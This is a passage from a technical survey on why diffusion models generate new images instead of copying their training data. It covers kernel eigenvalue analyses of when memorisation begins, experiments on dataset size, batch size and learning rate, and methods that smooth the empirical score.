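Guo and colleagues next tested inputs unlike the training data. After training on the digits 0 to 4, the gradients for these digits formed separate clusters, but those for 5 to 9 did not. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly, according to Morel's table of the results. Accuracy tended to be higher for printed digits whose gradients were more similar to those of their handwritten counterparts. Handwritten letters had uniformly low similarity to every digit. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network mainly memorises and interpolates within its training distribution. This conclusion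 is harsh, given the 77% accuracy on a style of digit that the network had never seen.

Where the kernel provides no correction, the effect of a network's initial parameters remains in its output, as a smaller experiment shows. A network with six ReLU units was trained on inputs between 0 and 1.98, with the threshold of one unit set at 2. That unit was never active during training, so its parameters kept their initial values. It became active on inputs above 2 and added an untrained contribution to the output, and the test loss stayed higher than in a run with all the thresholds inside the training range.

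They also prove that the error remaining at convergence lies in the null space of the kernel. The gradient of the loss is zero at convergence, so its dot product with ∇f(x) is zero for every x. In terms of the kernel, this means that the average over the data of K(x, x′) times the remaining error at x′ is zero for every x, which is the condition for the error to be in the null space. Their proof uses a loss averaged over the whole data distribution, so it does not cover overfitting to a finite training set.

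The same argument works for a denoiser D trained on noised training images. Its target is on average the empirical denoiser D*, so the remaining error is D − D*. If a network has converged and still generates new images, this error must lie in the null space of its kernel. For example, at σ = 0.3 the linear denoiser differs greatly from tanh(x/σ²) over much of the gap between the training points, but the difference multiplied by x averages to zero over the noised data. If the error does not lie in the null space, training has not converged, and further training brings the network closer to the empirical denoiser at a speed that depends on the kernel's eigenvalues.

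## When training reaches the memorising solution

The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel determine how long a network must train before it approaches the empirical denoiser. When the kernel stays fixed, the error along each eigenfunction decays as exp(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue and t is the training time. For a denoiser at a single noise level, the eigenfunctions are patterns over the noised training data. Training removes 95% of the error in a pattern by t = 3 if λ = 1, but takes until t = 3,000 if λ = 0.001.

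Neural networks usually have large eigenvalues for patterns that vary gently across the whole dataset and small ones for patterns that change over short distances, a tendency called spectral bias. The broad shape of the empirical score is close to the score of the noised true distribution and hardly depends on which examples are in the training set. The rest of the empirical score does depend on them, and at low noise it consists of sharp local fields, each pointing towards one training example. A network with spectral bias therefore learns the broad shape first.

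### Why the local fields take longer with more data

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, estimate the eigenvalues of the local fields. They take a noise level so low that the Gaussian bumps around different training examples hardly overlap, and a kernel K that depends only on the distance between two inputs. For a function φ that is zero outside one bump, the quotient

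R = ∫∫ φ(x) K(x, y) φ(y) pₙ(x) pₙ(y) dx dy / ∫ φ(x)² pₙ(x) dx

is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of the modes that make up φ. Inside the bump, the exact mixture pₙ is 1/n times a single Gaussian. The density appears twice in the numerator and once in the denominator, so R is proportional to 1/n.

The noise level enters through the shape of φ. Favero and colleagues use φ(x) = u · (x − xᵢ), with a smooth cutoff a few σ from the example xᵢ, where u is any unit vector. They call this function a scorelet. It takes opposite values on opposite sides of xᵢ, so the constant part of the kernel cancels in the numerator. What remains is the kernel's decline with distance, which for small distances r has the form K = K₀ − Cr^ν. Distances within the bump are proportional to σ, which gives R ∝ σ^ν/n. Learning the scorelets therefore takes a time of at least the order of

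n/σ^ν.

The exponent ν is 1 for the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks and 2 for smoother random-feature kernels. Doubling the dataset doubles the bound. But the eigenvalues for the broad shape converge to fixed values as n grows, so the time to learn that shape does not depend on n.

The bound applies to the slowest modes in a scorelet, and a network might begin to copy before it has learned all of them. Favero and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with one hidden layer and a nearly fixed kernel, and the measured time depended on n and σ as predicted. The same scaling held with an initialisation that lets the kernel change during training.

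### The delay in image and text models

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in a U-Net with 4 million parameters, trained on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA portraits of 32 × 32 pixels. FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of images. By the one-third rule, the network produced no copies until about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images. The two times coincide at roughly 330 images. Above that size, the network generates good new images for a period of training that lengthens linearly with the size of the dataset.

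The time at which the training and test losses at σ ≈ 0.14 separated also grew in proportion to n, and copies appeared some time later. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps. If the rule of 300 steps per image held for ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this network would start copying after about 384 million steps, nearly 4,000 times as many as it needs to reach its best quality.

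The onset of copying stayed proportional to n when Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, which agrees with the eigenvalue argument. They ran this test because copying might just require a fixed number of repetitions. With batches of 512 images, 300 steps per training image mean that the network has seen each image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset, so a fixed number of repetitions would also make the onset proportional to n. With the entire training set in every batch, it would make the onset independent of n.

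Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the network, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. The training time needed to reach good quality and the time at which copying starts both fell in inverse proportion to the width, so the smallest dataset with a usable window between them hardly changed. Training for three or eight times as long as good quality requires raises the dataset size needed to avoid copies. The researchers expect this size to approach a limit, beyond which the network lacks the capacity to memorise however long it trains.

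Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a U-Net with half a billion parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped the run on 16,384 images as the two losses separated, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. The onset of memorisation also grew linearly with dataset size when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and when they trained a 165-million-parameter text model on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages.

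In another experiment, two networks were trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA portraits, and both samplers were started from the same noise. Before memorisation began, the two networks generated nearly identical images. Afterwards, each network's images grew more similar to its own training set. Before memorisation, a network therefore depends very little on which images it was trained on.

This agreement does not show that the early networks had learned the true distribution. Favero and colleagues trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels, in which each hidden symbol expands into two symbols on the level below. With three levels, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 strings. A network trained on 256 strings produced valid strings only once it was copying its training data, while a network trained on 16,384 produced valid new strings before it began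 to copy. With five levels, learning the rules takes about 10,000 strings. A network trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels, but its errors at the highest levels fell only when it began to copy. Before then, two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings had similar outputs, although neither had learned the whole grammar. Early stopping can therefore ensure that outputs are new, but their fidelity depends on how much the network can learn from the data before copying begins.

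### Two groups of eigenvalues

Training a random-feature network changes only the second of its two layers. The first keeps its random initial weights, so the gradient kernel is constant and the eigenvalue calculation is exact. George, Veiga and Macris, in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, derive the training and test errors of such networks for Gaussian data, in the limit where the dimension d, the number of examples n and the number of features p all grow in fixed proportion. Bonnaire and colleagues extend the analysis to include training time.

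When p is larger than n and both are much larger than d, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two groups. The first contains d large eigenvalues that do not depend on n. While the network learns the corresponding modes, the training and test losses fall together and the network approaches the true score, which is linear for Gaussian data. The second contains n small eigenvalues, and the losses separate when the network learns their modes. The time this takes is proportional to n if p is much larger than n. When n exceeds p, the network can no longer represent the empirical score, though it still overfits a little. Bonnaire and colleagues confirmed these predictions in simulations with d = 100, where the loss curves for different n separated at the same point once they rescaled time by the predicted factor. They derived the eigenvalues for general variance with the replica method, a heuristic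 technique from statistical physics.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace the small eigenvalues to the repeated noising of each image. In place of fresh noise at every step, they give each of the n images m fixed noisy copies. With m = 1 the problem is ordinary regression with noisy labels, and as m grows it approaches the real training loss. They calculate the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values between all nm noisy inputs, when n is proportional to d and the kernel is fixed:

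- The large eigenvalues are of order nm/d, and their modes follow the main directions in which the data vary. They exist even when m = 1.
- The small eigenvalues are of order m. They appear only when m is at least 2, and their modes contain the differences between noisy copies of the same image.

All the noisy inputs help the network learn the main directions of the data, but only the m noisy copies of an image help it learn how that image's noise varies. In suitable units, the network learns the main directions in a time of order 1 and the differences between copies in a time of order n/d.

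With more data, such a kernel can learn more than linear structure. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), it learns polynomials of the input up to degree k. It learns degree p in a time of order d^(p−1), and it still learns the differences between copies last, at time n/d. For n proportional to d, Urfin and colleagues also calculate the error at the end of training. This error includes a bias that does not shrink as n/d grows, whereas with the best stopping time the bias falls as (d/n)².

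These results assume a single noise level, data that are linear mixtures of independent variables, and a fixed kernel that depends on the inner product of two inputs. Urfin and colleagues checked them on real portraits from CelebA, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and a noise level of about 0.05. The eigenvalues again formed two groups, and only the top group grew with n. However, this group had about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted d, which they attribute to the very uneven variance of natural images.

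They then kept only the r largest modes of the kernel, which approximates stopping the training early. Across datasets of up to 3,072 portraits, with eight noisy versions of each, FID fell at about the same r, but the r at which copies of training images appeared grew in proportion to the number of portraits. With 3,072 portraits, intermediate values of r gave new faces, and using all 24,576 modes reproduced the training images. The copy test started sampling from noise vectors that the kernel had been fitted to, which makes copies more likely than starting from fresh noise.

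The most direct evidence comes from an ordinary U-Net trained on 256 portraits. Its kernel changed during training, but the two groups of eigenvalues persisted while the share of copies rose from zero to 86%. Urfin and colleagues then added a parameter penalty strong enough to damp every mode below the nth eigenvalue. With the penalty, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without it, and its test loss was no worse. Damping the slow modes therefore prevented copying in a practical network, at least on a small dataset.

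### Low training loss without copies

A network can learn the slow modes without copying its training data. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues study a fixed kernel with n proportional to d, and find that the training loss can fall almost to zero long before sampling returns training examples. They distinguish three phases. The table gives the results for the denoiser when the data have mean zero, and its last column gives the squared error per pixel on new noisy images, in units of the data's variance per pixel.

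| Training time | Output for a noised training image | Output for a new noisy image | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| About d | Mainly a linear estimate | Linear estimate from the sample covariance | Lowest of the run |
| Higher powers of d | The training image | Zero, the mean of the data | 1 |
| Longer than any power of d | The training image | The nearest training image | 2 |

The error doubles in the last phase because the output is a wrong image. In high dimensions this image is nearly perpendicular to the right one, so the squared error is roughly the sum of their squared lengths.

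In the middle phase, the denoiser consists of a linear function and a separate correction around each training image. The corrections reproduce the training images, but they act only near the thin shells where the noised copies lie. The linear part loses the covariance it learned earlier and ends up treating its whole input as noise. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove that the sampler's path stays nearly perpendicular to every training image, so it never reaches the corrections and the samples are Gaussian. Their proof covers training times somewhat beyond d (up to about d^(7/6)), and they expect the result to hold for longer. The samples are new, but they can match the true distribution only if it is Gaussian. As the linear part approaches zero at every noise level, the flow shrinks its starting noise towards the mean of the data, and the samples lose even the data's covariance.

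The corrections start to form at a time proportional to n, which matches when Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues saw the training and test losses separate. The theory predicts that copies appear only after a time longer than any power of d, but in the U-Nets they followed fairly soon after the losses separated. Real images and networks break the theory's assumptions, which could explain this mismatch. The theory uses a separate kernel for each noise level, treats all directions in pixel space alike, and excludes data near a low-dimensional surface. It does fit Kaiser and Kollmann's finding that a denoiser can overfit without producing visible copies.

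The numerical checks use only Gaussian data. The training curves come from simulations of the simplified linear model with its corrections, not the full kernel or a network. These checks support the formulas derived from the simplified model, but they cannot show how well that model describes an image generator.

### Sweeps over data, networks and batches

Marion and Wu tested how far these predictions hold in networks closer to practical ones. They trained U-Nets with class labels on CIFAR-10, using the Adam optimiser, and varied one setting at a time:

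| Setting | Range | Effect of an increase on the onset | Effect of an increase on best fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | Sooner | Better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | Sooner, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Later, after adjusting for step size | Better |

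They define the onset as the step at which the test loss begins to diverge from the training loss, so strictly it marks the start of overfitting, not the first copied training image. Best fidelity is the smallest distance between generated and real images before the onset, which excludes good scores that result from copying. The distance used is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of feature vectors along many one-dimensional projections.

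Larger datasets also made the share of copies rise more slowly once copying began. Enlarging the network and shrinking the dataset both raise the number of parameters per image, but they have different effects. A larger network overfits sooner but reaches better fidelity before then, so the ratio of capacity to data can't predict the outcome by itself.

Marion and Wu's batch-size result conflicts with the earlier experiments. They found that overfitting begins after a fixed number of passes through the data, so it begins after fewer steps when batches are larger. By this rule, a network trained on the full dataset at every step would begin to overfit after the same number of steps whatever the dataset size n. Bonnaire and colleagues found instead that the number of steps grew in proportion to n, and Favero and colleagues found that it hardly changed between small batches and the full dataset.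 Marion and Wu's rule may hold only for small batches, or it may depend on Adam.

In a run on 2,048 images with the default settings, the distance between the generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Marion and Wu had predicted that the distance would fall while the network generalised and rise once it memorised. Double descent in supervised learning usually concerns only the test error, but here the distances to the training and test images stayed nearly equal and both showed it, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain it. Between the two falls, the network had a low training loss but generated images far from both sets.

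One possible cause of the double descent is that networks learn to remove strong noise before weak noise. Marion and Wu tested this by splitting the loss by noise level and found no clear pattern. Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves on CelebA show a similar double descent, especially with 1,024 images, but Marion and Wu did not see one in comparable experiments on ImageNet. The cause is still unknown. The eigenvalue theories predict a smooth transition from the broad shape to the local fields, so they do not explain the double descent.

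### Learning rates and sharp minima

So far, the finite speed of training has kept the network away from the empirical score. A large learning rate might keep it away permanently. Suppose the loss has curvature λ in some direction at a minimum. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by |1 − ηλ|. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, and training cannot settle there.

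*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units, and fixed input weights of +1 or −1. At low noise the empirical score turns sharply between neighbouring training examples. A ReLU network can make such a turn only with large output weights on units whose thresholds lie there. Each of these units is active for all inputs on one side of its threshold, so a slight shift in the threshold changes the output at many training inputs, which gives the loss high curvature. For a fixed dataset and small enough σ, Wu and colleagues prove that learning rates above a value proportional to σ² rule out stable minima whose loss is arbitrarily close to that of the empirical score. The proof also holds for exact gradients, so the effect does not depend on random batches.

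With the limit on the output weights that Wu and colleagues suggest, their theorem's lower bound on the excess loss shrinks as σ²⁰. This rules out a perfect match with the empirical score but not a very close one, so a sampler could still return near-copies of the training data.

Sharpness also depends on how the parameters enter the network. In the earlier example with training points at ±1, the denoiser tanh(bx) equals the empirical denoiser when b = 1/σ². At σ = 0.3, tanh(bx) is almost flat wherever the noised data usually lie, so the curvature of half the squared error at this minimum is only about 0.000003. The minimum is therefore stable for learning rates up to several hundred thousand. The argument requires a network in which steep functions make the loss sharp, and the theorem does not show that U-Nets have this property.

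Wu and colleagues tested the idea on networks with 1,000 hidden units, training for more epochs at lower learning rates to keep the runs comparable. With 20 training points on a line, larger learning rates kept the learned score further from the empirical one. With ten points in a plane, a learning rate of 0.05 gave samples close to the training points, while a rate of 2 gave samples close to a Gaussian fitted to those points. Raising the dimension up to 400 at a fixed learning rate also moved the samples away from the training points and towards a fitted Gaussian. Because the training data were Gaussian, we cannot tell from these tests whether a large learning rate preserves any finer structure.

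Marion and Wu's results on CIFAR-10 only partly fit this theory. Larger learning rates delayed the onset of copying, measured in steps times learning rate, and improved the best fidelity, as the theory suggests. Their largest rate, 0.0004, was close to the point where training diverged. However, the theory describes the minimum where training ends, and the improvement in fidelity appeared long before that, while the network was still generating new images. Once copying had begun, neither the learning rate nor the batch size had a strong effect.

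## Smoothed mixtures and learned bandwidths

Early stopping and large learning rates both make a network learn a smoother function than the empirical denoiser, but knowing this doesn't give a formula for the function. Several researchers have proposed formulas that keep a mixture over whole training examples but change its kernel, so that a single example no longer determines the output at low noise.

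### Averages of training examples

Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, start from spectral bias. They imitate a network's preference for gentle functions by smoothing the empirical score on purpose, and they sample from the result without training anything. At low noise, in the present notation, their denoiser is

D̃(x; σ) = (1/M) Σₘ D*(x + wεₘ; σ).

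The M random shifts εₘ stay the same throughout sampling, and w sets the width of the smoothing.

At low noise, D* returns the training example nearest to its input. The shifted inputs can have different nearest examples, and D̃ then returns the average, or barycentre, of those examples. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that, as the sampling steps get smaller, the samples converge to barycentres of M training examples, where the same example can be counted more than once.

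Multiplying out the M softmax averages shows which barycentres count most. Each choice of M examples gets the product of their softmax weights. Apart from a term for the shifts, the exponents add up to

−M(‖x − c‖² + V)/2σ²,

where c is the average of the chosen examples and V is their variance around it. Tight groups of examples close to x therefore dominate.

Each sampling step needs a sum over the whole training set, so Scarvelis and colleagues estimate this sum from the nearest neighbours and a few random examples. They also skip most steps by starting from a random training example plus noise, and they prove that the resulting error grows at most in proportion to w. For images they start as late as σ ≈ 0.02, so each sample begins as a slightly noisy training image and anything new in it comes from the averaging.

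They tested the effect of w on 500 points from a two-dimensional checkerboard. Without smoothing, the samples were the training points. With w = 0.26, the samples lay between neighbouring points and were closer to the true distribution. With w = 1, they spread over the whole region that the training points enclose, including the empty squares, and their distance from the true distribution rose sharply.

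On 128 × 128 butterfly pictures, the method scored 0.011 on the kernel inception distance (KID), a metric related to FID where lower is better. A diffusion model trained for about five hours on one GPU scored 0.022. The smoothed sampler's pictures had softer details, and Scarvelis and colleagues note that averaging works here because the butterflies are well aligned. Averages of ordinary photographs rarely look like photographs, so for CelebA portraits they averaged the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that encodes and reconstructs images. This gave a KID of 0.092, compared with 0.108 for a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generative model. They discarded samples identical to a training code, so the smoothing did not prevent every copy.

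Robot control suits this method better, because the average of two similar movements is often a sensible movement. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) use the same smoothing to generate a robot's actions from recorded demonstrations, and add a second kernel that favours demonstrations from similar situations. On the benchmark task Square, their method succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 14% for repeating the nearest recorded action and about 90% for trained diffusion models. On another task, Can, their method succeeded in only 29% of runs, while the trained models succeeded almost every time. Mishra and Manchester suspect that the cans' starting positions varied too much for the demonstrations to cover.

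### How much smoothing two points need

The training points −1 and +1 show how sensitive the result is to w. At low noise their empirical denoiser, tanh(x/σ²), is practically a step from −1 to +1. Replace the random shifts with an average over the window from x − w to x + w. The smoothed denoiser is then

D̃(x) = x/w for |x| < w, and −1 or +1 outside that range.

Inside the range, the sampler follows dx/dσ = (1 − 1/w)x/σ, so x is proportional to σ^(1 − 1/w). If w is below 1, the exponent is negative and x grows as the noise falls, until it leaves the range and moves to the nearest training point. If w is above 1, x shrinks towards the midpoint. x stays constant only if w = 1. The table shows two points as σ falls from 0.3 to 0.002.

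| Half-width w | End point from x = 0.2 | End point from x = 0.5 | Limit as σ goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.87 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | no movement |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |

Because the sampler stops at a positive noise level, widths close to 1 also leave some spread. The right width is half the distance between the training points, so it depends on the data. For three points at 0, 1 and 4, no single width suits both gaps, because one needs a width of 0.5 and the other 1.5. With w = 0.5, samples spread between 0 and 1, but those between 1 and 4 end at either 1 or 4. With w = 1.5, samples spread between 2 and 4, but those below 2 move to 0.5, the midpoint of 0 and 1.

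The width w needs less careful tuning when the number of shifts is small. With M = 4 evenly spaced shifts, at ±w/4 and ±3w/4, the denoiser for −1 and +1 can return only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The values ±0.5 are then possible end points for any w between 2/3 and 2. However, the samples occupy at most five positions, all fixed in advance by the training points.

Even the perfect width does not guarantee a good distribution. At w = 1 the smoothed score is zero everywhere between −1 and +1, as it would be for a uniform density, so it leaves samples there where they are. If the exact denoiser runs down to σ = 0.3 before the smoothing starts, only about 5% of samples lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and under the one-third rule, nearly all the others count as copies. For the same reason, *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) limits its result to the distribution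 that a sampler would reach if it took enough corrective steps to settle under a smoothed score. An ordinary reverse diffusion generally ends at a different distribution.

### Smoothing the log density

*Kernel-Smoothed Scores for Denoising Diffusion* (Gabriel, Ged and colleagues, 2025) derives the density whose score is the smoothed empirical score. The empirical score is the gradient of log pₙ(x; σ), so averaging it with a kernel of width w gives the gradient of the averaged log density. The smoothed score's density is therefore the exponential of that average, normalised to integrate to one.

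Smoothing log pₙ differs from widening the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate, which spreads probability in every direction. If the data lie in a flat subspace, then perpendicular to it log pₙ is −‖x⊥‖²/2σ² plus a constant, where x⊥ is the part of x outside the subspace. Averaging this quadratic with a Gaussian only adds another constant, so the density keeps its width σ perpendicular to the subspace, while the smoothing fills gaps between examples within it. Gabriel and colleagues prove this for flat subspaces and expect their results to hold, up to constants, for gently curved surfaces.

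They treat the empirical denoiser as a noisy estimate of the true one. For data in a k-dimensional subspace, its variance at low noise is of order σ²/(Nσᵏ), where N is the number of training examples. Smoothing reduces this to σ²/(Nwᵏ). Estimates at inputs much further apart than σ are nearly independent, so a region of width w contains about (w/σ)ᵏ of them, and averaging them has the same effect as multiplying the dataset by that factor. Smoothing also adds a bias, because it blurs the true denoiser. Balancing the two errors gives a best width of order

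(σ²/N)^(1/(k+4)),

which shrinks as the noise falls or the dataset grows.

The gain from smoothing can be large. With k = 10 and σ = 0.1, the bound for the unsmoothed sampler requires more than about σ⁻ᵏ = 10¹⁰ examples. With w = σ^0.75, or about 0.18, the number falls to 10^7.5, or about 30 million, though it still grows exponentially with k. These figures come from upper bounds with the constants omitted, so they show how the requirement scales, not how many images a model needs. In a test with 100 samples from a four-dimensional Gaussian, the best smoothing helped as much as using a dataset up to seven times larger.

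The calculation replaces the empirical denoiser's random error with a Gaussian one. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed dataset, this fails when the noise level is too low. At those noise levels, one example dominates the softmax and copying begins. The best width also differs from the one in the two-point example, where it stays at half the gap however low the noise falls, because the theory assumes enough data for many examples to lie within reach.

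Gabriel and colleagues' analysis does not cover networks, but they fitted one to the points −1 and +1 and found that its output resembled the empirical denoiser smoothed with a Gaussian of width 0.15. This smoothing is visible but far too weak to prevent copying. For these two points at low noise, Gaussian smoothing of width s gives the denoiser erf(x/(s√2)), where erf is the S-shaped error function. If s is above √(2/π), about 0.8, every sample ends at the midpoint. At s = 0.7 samples end near ±0.64, and at s = 0.15 they end practically at the training points, ±1.

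### Softer softmax weights

Zhou and colleagues change the weights directly. In the simplest version, dividing the exponents by a temperature T gives

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2Tσ²).

A temperature T above 1 spreads the weight over more examples. The softened weights equal the exact mixture's weights at noise level σ√T, so the softened denoiser is D*(x; σ√T), the empirical denoiser for noise level σ√T applied to an image with noise level σ. For the points −1 and +1 it is tanh(x/(Tσ²)). With a fixed T, the step at zero still becomes arbitrarily steep as σ falls, so the temperature only delays the collapse. Zhou and colleagues therefore raise T as the noise falls, for example as T = 7/σ. But Tσ² = 7σ still goes to zero, and they concede that samples may eventually collapse unless the sampler stops early.

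The full method also removes the noise level from the network's input. For a noisy image x, each training example then contributes mainly through the noise level that fits its distance from x, and its weight is proportional to that distance raised to the power −(d − 2). For a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3072), an example that is 1% further away than another still has a weight about 10¹³ times smaller. Dividing the exponent by the temperature T = 100 reduces this factor to 1.4, so most of the smoothing between examples at similar distances comes from the temperature.

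Zhou and colleagues train a network to match the softened score, whereas Scarvelis and colleagues use no network. Below a chosen noise level, the network's target for each noisy image is the softened average over the K training images nearest to its source image. Zhou and colleagues find these neighbours either by pixel distance or in the feature space of an image classifier.

Averaging images with similar features harms sample quality much less than averaging images that are close in pixels, although the difference is small at milder settings. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an FID of 6.5 (lower is better). Training with T = 7/σ and 100 neighbours raised it to 50.8 when the neighbours were chosen by pixel distance, but only to 8.0 when they were chosen by features. With T = 5/σ and 30 neighbours, pixel distance gave 8.6 and features gave 8.1.

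These scores do not show that the images were new. Zhou and colleagues treat a low ratio of test FID to training FID as a sign of generalisation, but the ratio was already 1.01 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Marion and Wu found that distances to training and test images stay nearly equal even when a model copies. Clearer evidence comes from training on 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats with long ears. An ordinary network reproduced its training images, while the softened training gave new combinations, such as a grey cat with a caracal's face and short ears.

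Zhou and colleagues also measured how much real networks smooth. They took pairs of nearby inputs on either side of the boundary between two training images and recorded how far one sampling step drove them apart. At low noise, this expansion was very large for the empirical score but much smaller for the trained networks, close to that of a mixture with softened weights. However, the ordinary network in this test copied the cats and caracals it was trained on, so a network can be much smoother than the empirical score and still not produce new samples.

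### Learned covariance around each example

A fixed bandwidth cannot suit gaps of different sizes, but the data could supply a different one around each example. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein proximal operators describe score-based generative models and resolve memorization*, arrive at such a model from the theory of optimal transport. A proximal operator takes one careful step towards a goal, trading progress against the distance moved. Here the starting point is a distribution ρ₀, and the step goes to the distribution ρ that minimises

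β²H(ρ, π) + W₂(ρ₀, ρ)²/2T.

H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π over ρ, which is low if ρ lies where the data distribution π has high density. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn ρ₀ into ρ. The constants β and T set the noise strength and the length of the process.

Zhang and colleagues add random diffusion to the movement of the samples. The best movement then satisfies two coupled differential equations, one for a function U that steers it. Substituting U = −β² log η turns the equation for U into the heat equation for η, which starts from the data distribution and blurs it with a Gaussian. So η is the density of the noised data, and −∇U is β² times its score. The other equation describes samples moving along this score, as in the reverse process of a diffusion model. If the heat equation starts from the finite training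 set, η is the exact Gaussian mixture, and the model reproduces training examples.

The long derivation thus leads back to the known formula, and what prevents copying is a change in the starting point. Zhang and colleagues replace each isolated training point Zᵢ with a Gaussian that has its own precision matrix Γ(Zᵢ), the inverse of its covariance. At noise level σ, the density is

p(x; σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ N(x; Zᵢ, Γ(Zᵢ)⁻¹ + σ²I),

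where I is the identity matrix. (The paper prints the determinant of Γ in the normalising factor, where a Gaussian needs its square root.) Adding noise only adds σ²I to each covariance, so fitting the matrices at σ = 0 determines the score at every other noise level.

If every matrix were the same multiple of the identity, the model would be a kernel density estimate with a single bandwidth, which is what a sampler produces when it stops early. In the paper's two-dimensional examples, a small bandwidth left the density patchy and a large one blurred thin shapes. A separate matrix for each Gaussian lets it be long in the directions the data vary and narrow across them. A small neural network computes the matrices from the positions Zᵢ.

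The training loss must not reward copying. Zhang and colleagues use implicit score matching, which averages

‖∇ log p(x)‖² + 2Δ log p(x)

over the training data, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. This is the squared distance to the true score with the unknown constant removed by integration by parts. If every training point were also a centre, the model could make this loss arbitrarily negative by shrinking all the Gaussians, since the first term is nearly zero at a centre and the second goes to minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues use only 5,000 of 50,000 training points as centres. At the remaining points, the first term grows faster than the second as the Gaussians shrink, so the loss prevents them from collapsing. The small number of centres also keeps the model far from the 80% of the training set at which Buchanan and colleagues saw their mixtures begin to copy.

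On two thin crescents in the plane, the model matched the true distribution after 50,000 training steps. An ordinary diffusion network with the same hidden layers still fitted the crescents poorly after a million steps. The learned covariances were ellipses that followed the curves. The largest test was a rolled-up sheet with noise in six dimensions. For 32 × 32 colour images, each covariance matrix would need about 4.7 million numbers, and Zhang and colleagues concede that kernel models generally do not scale to high dimensions. They did not test the model on images or count how many samples copied training data.

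Zhang and colleagues write that they welcome the description of their model as "simply a Gaussian mixture model" trained by implicit score matching. Sampling does not require a diffusion process, since a program can pick a centre and add Gaussian noise with the learned covariance. Every sample is thus a training example plus a random displacement, and it is new only to the extent that the displacement is large and keeps the sample close to the true data. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an ordinary score network implicitly learns such centres and precision matrices. Their only support is that their formula can be written as a shallow network, which does not show that other networks compute it.

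Later work has applied the regularised Wasserstein proximal operator to sampling from a density whose formula is already known. In *Preconditioned Regularized Wasserstein Proximal Sampling* (2025), a set of moving particles replaces the training examples, and each particle's score is a softmax-weighted sum over the others, with distances measured using a chosen matrix. *Accelerated Regularized Wasserstein Proximal Sampling Algorithms* (2026) continues this work. The particles are temporary and the target density is given, so neither method has a training set to memorise.

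### Chen's theorem

All these methods impose the smoothing from outside. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, asks whether training a network produces the right smoothing by itself. Chen's theorem uses an earlier result that, for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, penalising large weights is essentially equivalent to penalising ∫|f″(x)|dx, the total bending of the network's function f. Chen therefore looks for the score function that bends least among those whose loss, relative to the empirical score of the training points −1 and +1, is below a small number ε.

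Chen proves that, at low noise, a function made of three straight pieces comes close to this minimum. Written as a denoiser, it is

D(x) = x/(1 − κσ) for |x| < 1 − κσ, and −1 or +1 outside that range,

where κ is a constant that depends on ε. This is the window average from the two-point example with w = 1 − κσ. The width approaches 1, half the gap between the points, exactly as the noise disappears. Under this denoiser, samples in the middle range stretch outwards by the finite factor 1/(1 − κσ₀), where σ₀ is the noise level at which the smoothing begins, and they end spread between the training points. The other samples end on −1 or +1.

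Under the theorem's constants, few samples end between the two training points. As σ goes to zero, the smoothed score has an appreciable error only where noise has carried an example more than κσ towards the other point, so the loss depends only on κ. The theorem requires ε below 0.015, which makes κ at least about 1.9. If sampling starts from the noised training points, as in Chen's analysis, the noise exceeds 1.9σ towards the other point for 2.8% of samples, and the other 97% end on a training point. With κ = 1, 16% would end in between, but the loss would be 0.075, five times the limit. The guarantee on bending also tightens only as ε falls, from nearly twice the minimum at ε = 0.015 to 25% above it at ε = 0.001, where only about 0.3% of samples avoid the training points. A network that also smooths at higher noise levels could leave more samples in between, but the theorem does not cover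 those levels.

In more dimensions, Chen places the training points at equal distances along a line. Perpendicular to the line, the empirical score is −x/σ², which is already linear, so smoothing does not change it. The samples still fall onto the line and spread out along it as before. Stopping the sampler early, by contrast, leaves noise in every direction. The multidimensional theorem uses a different measure of bending from the penalty that weight decay imposes on a two-layer network, so its link to training is weaker.

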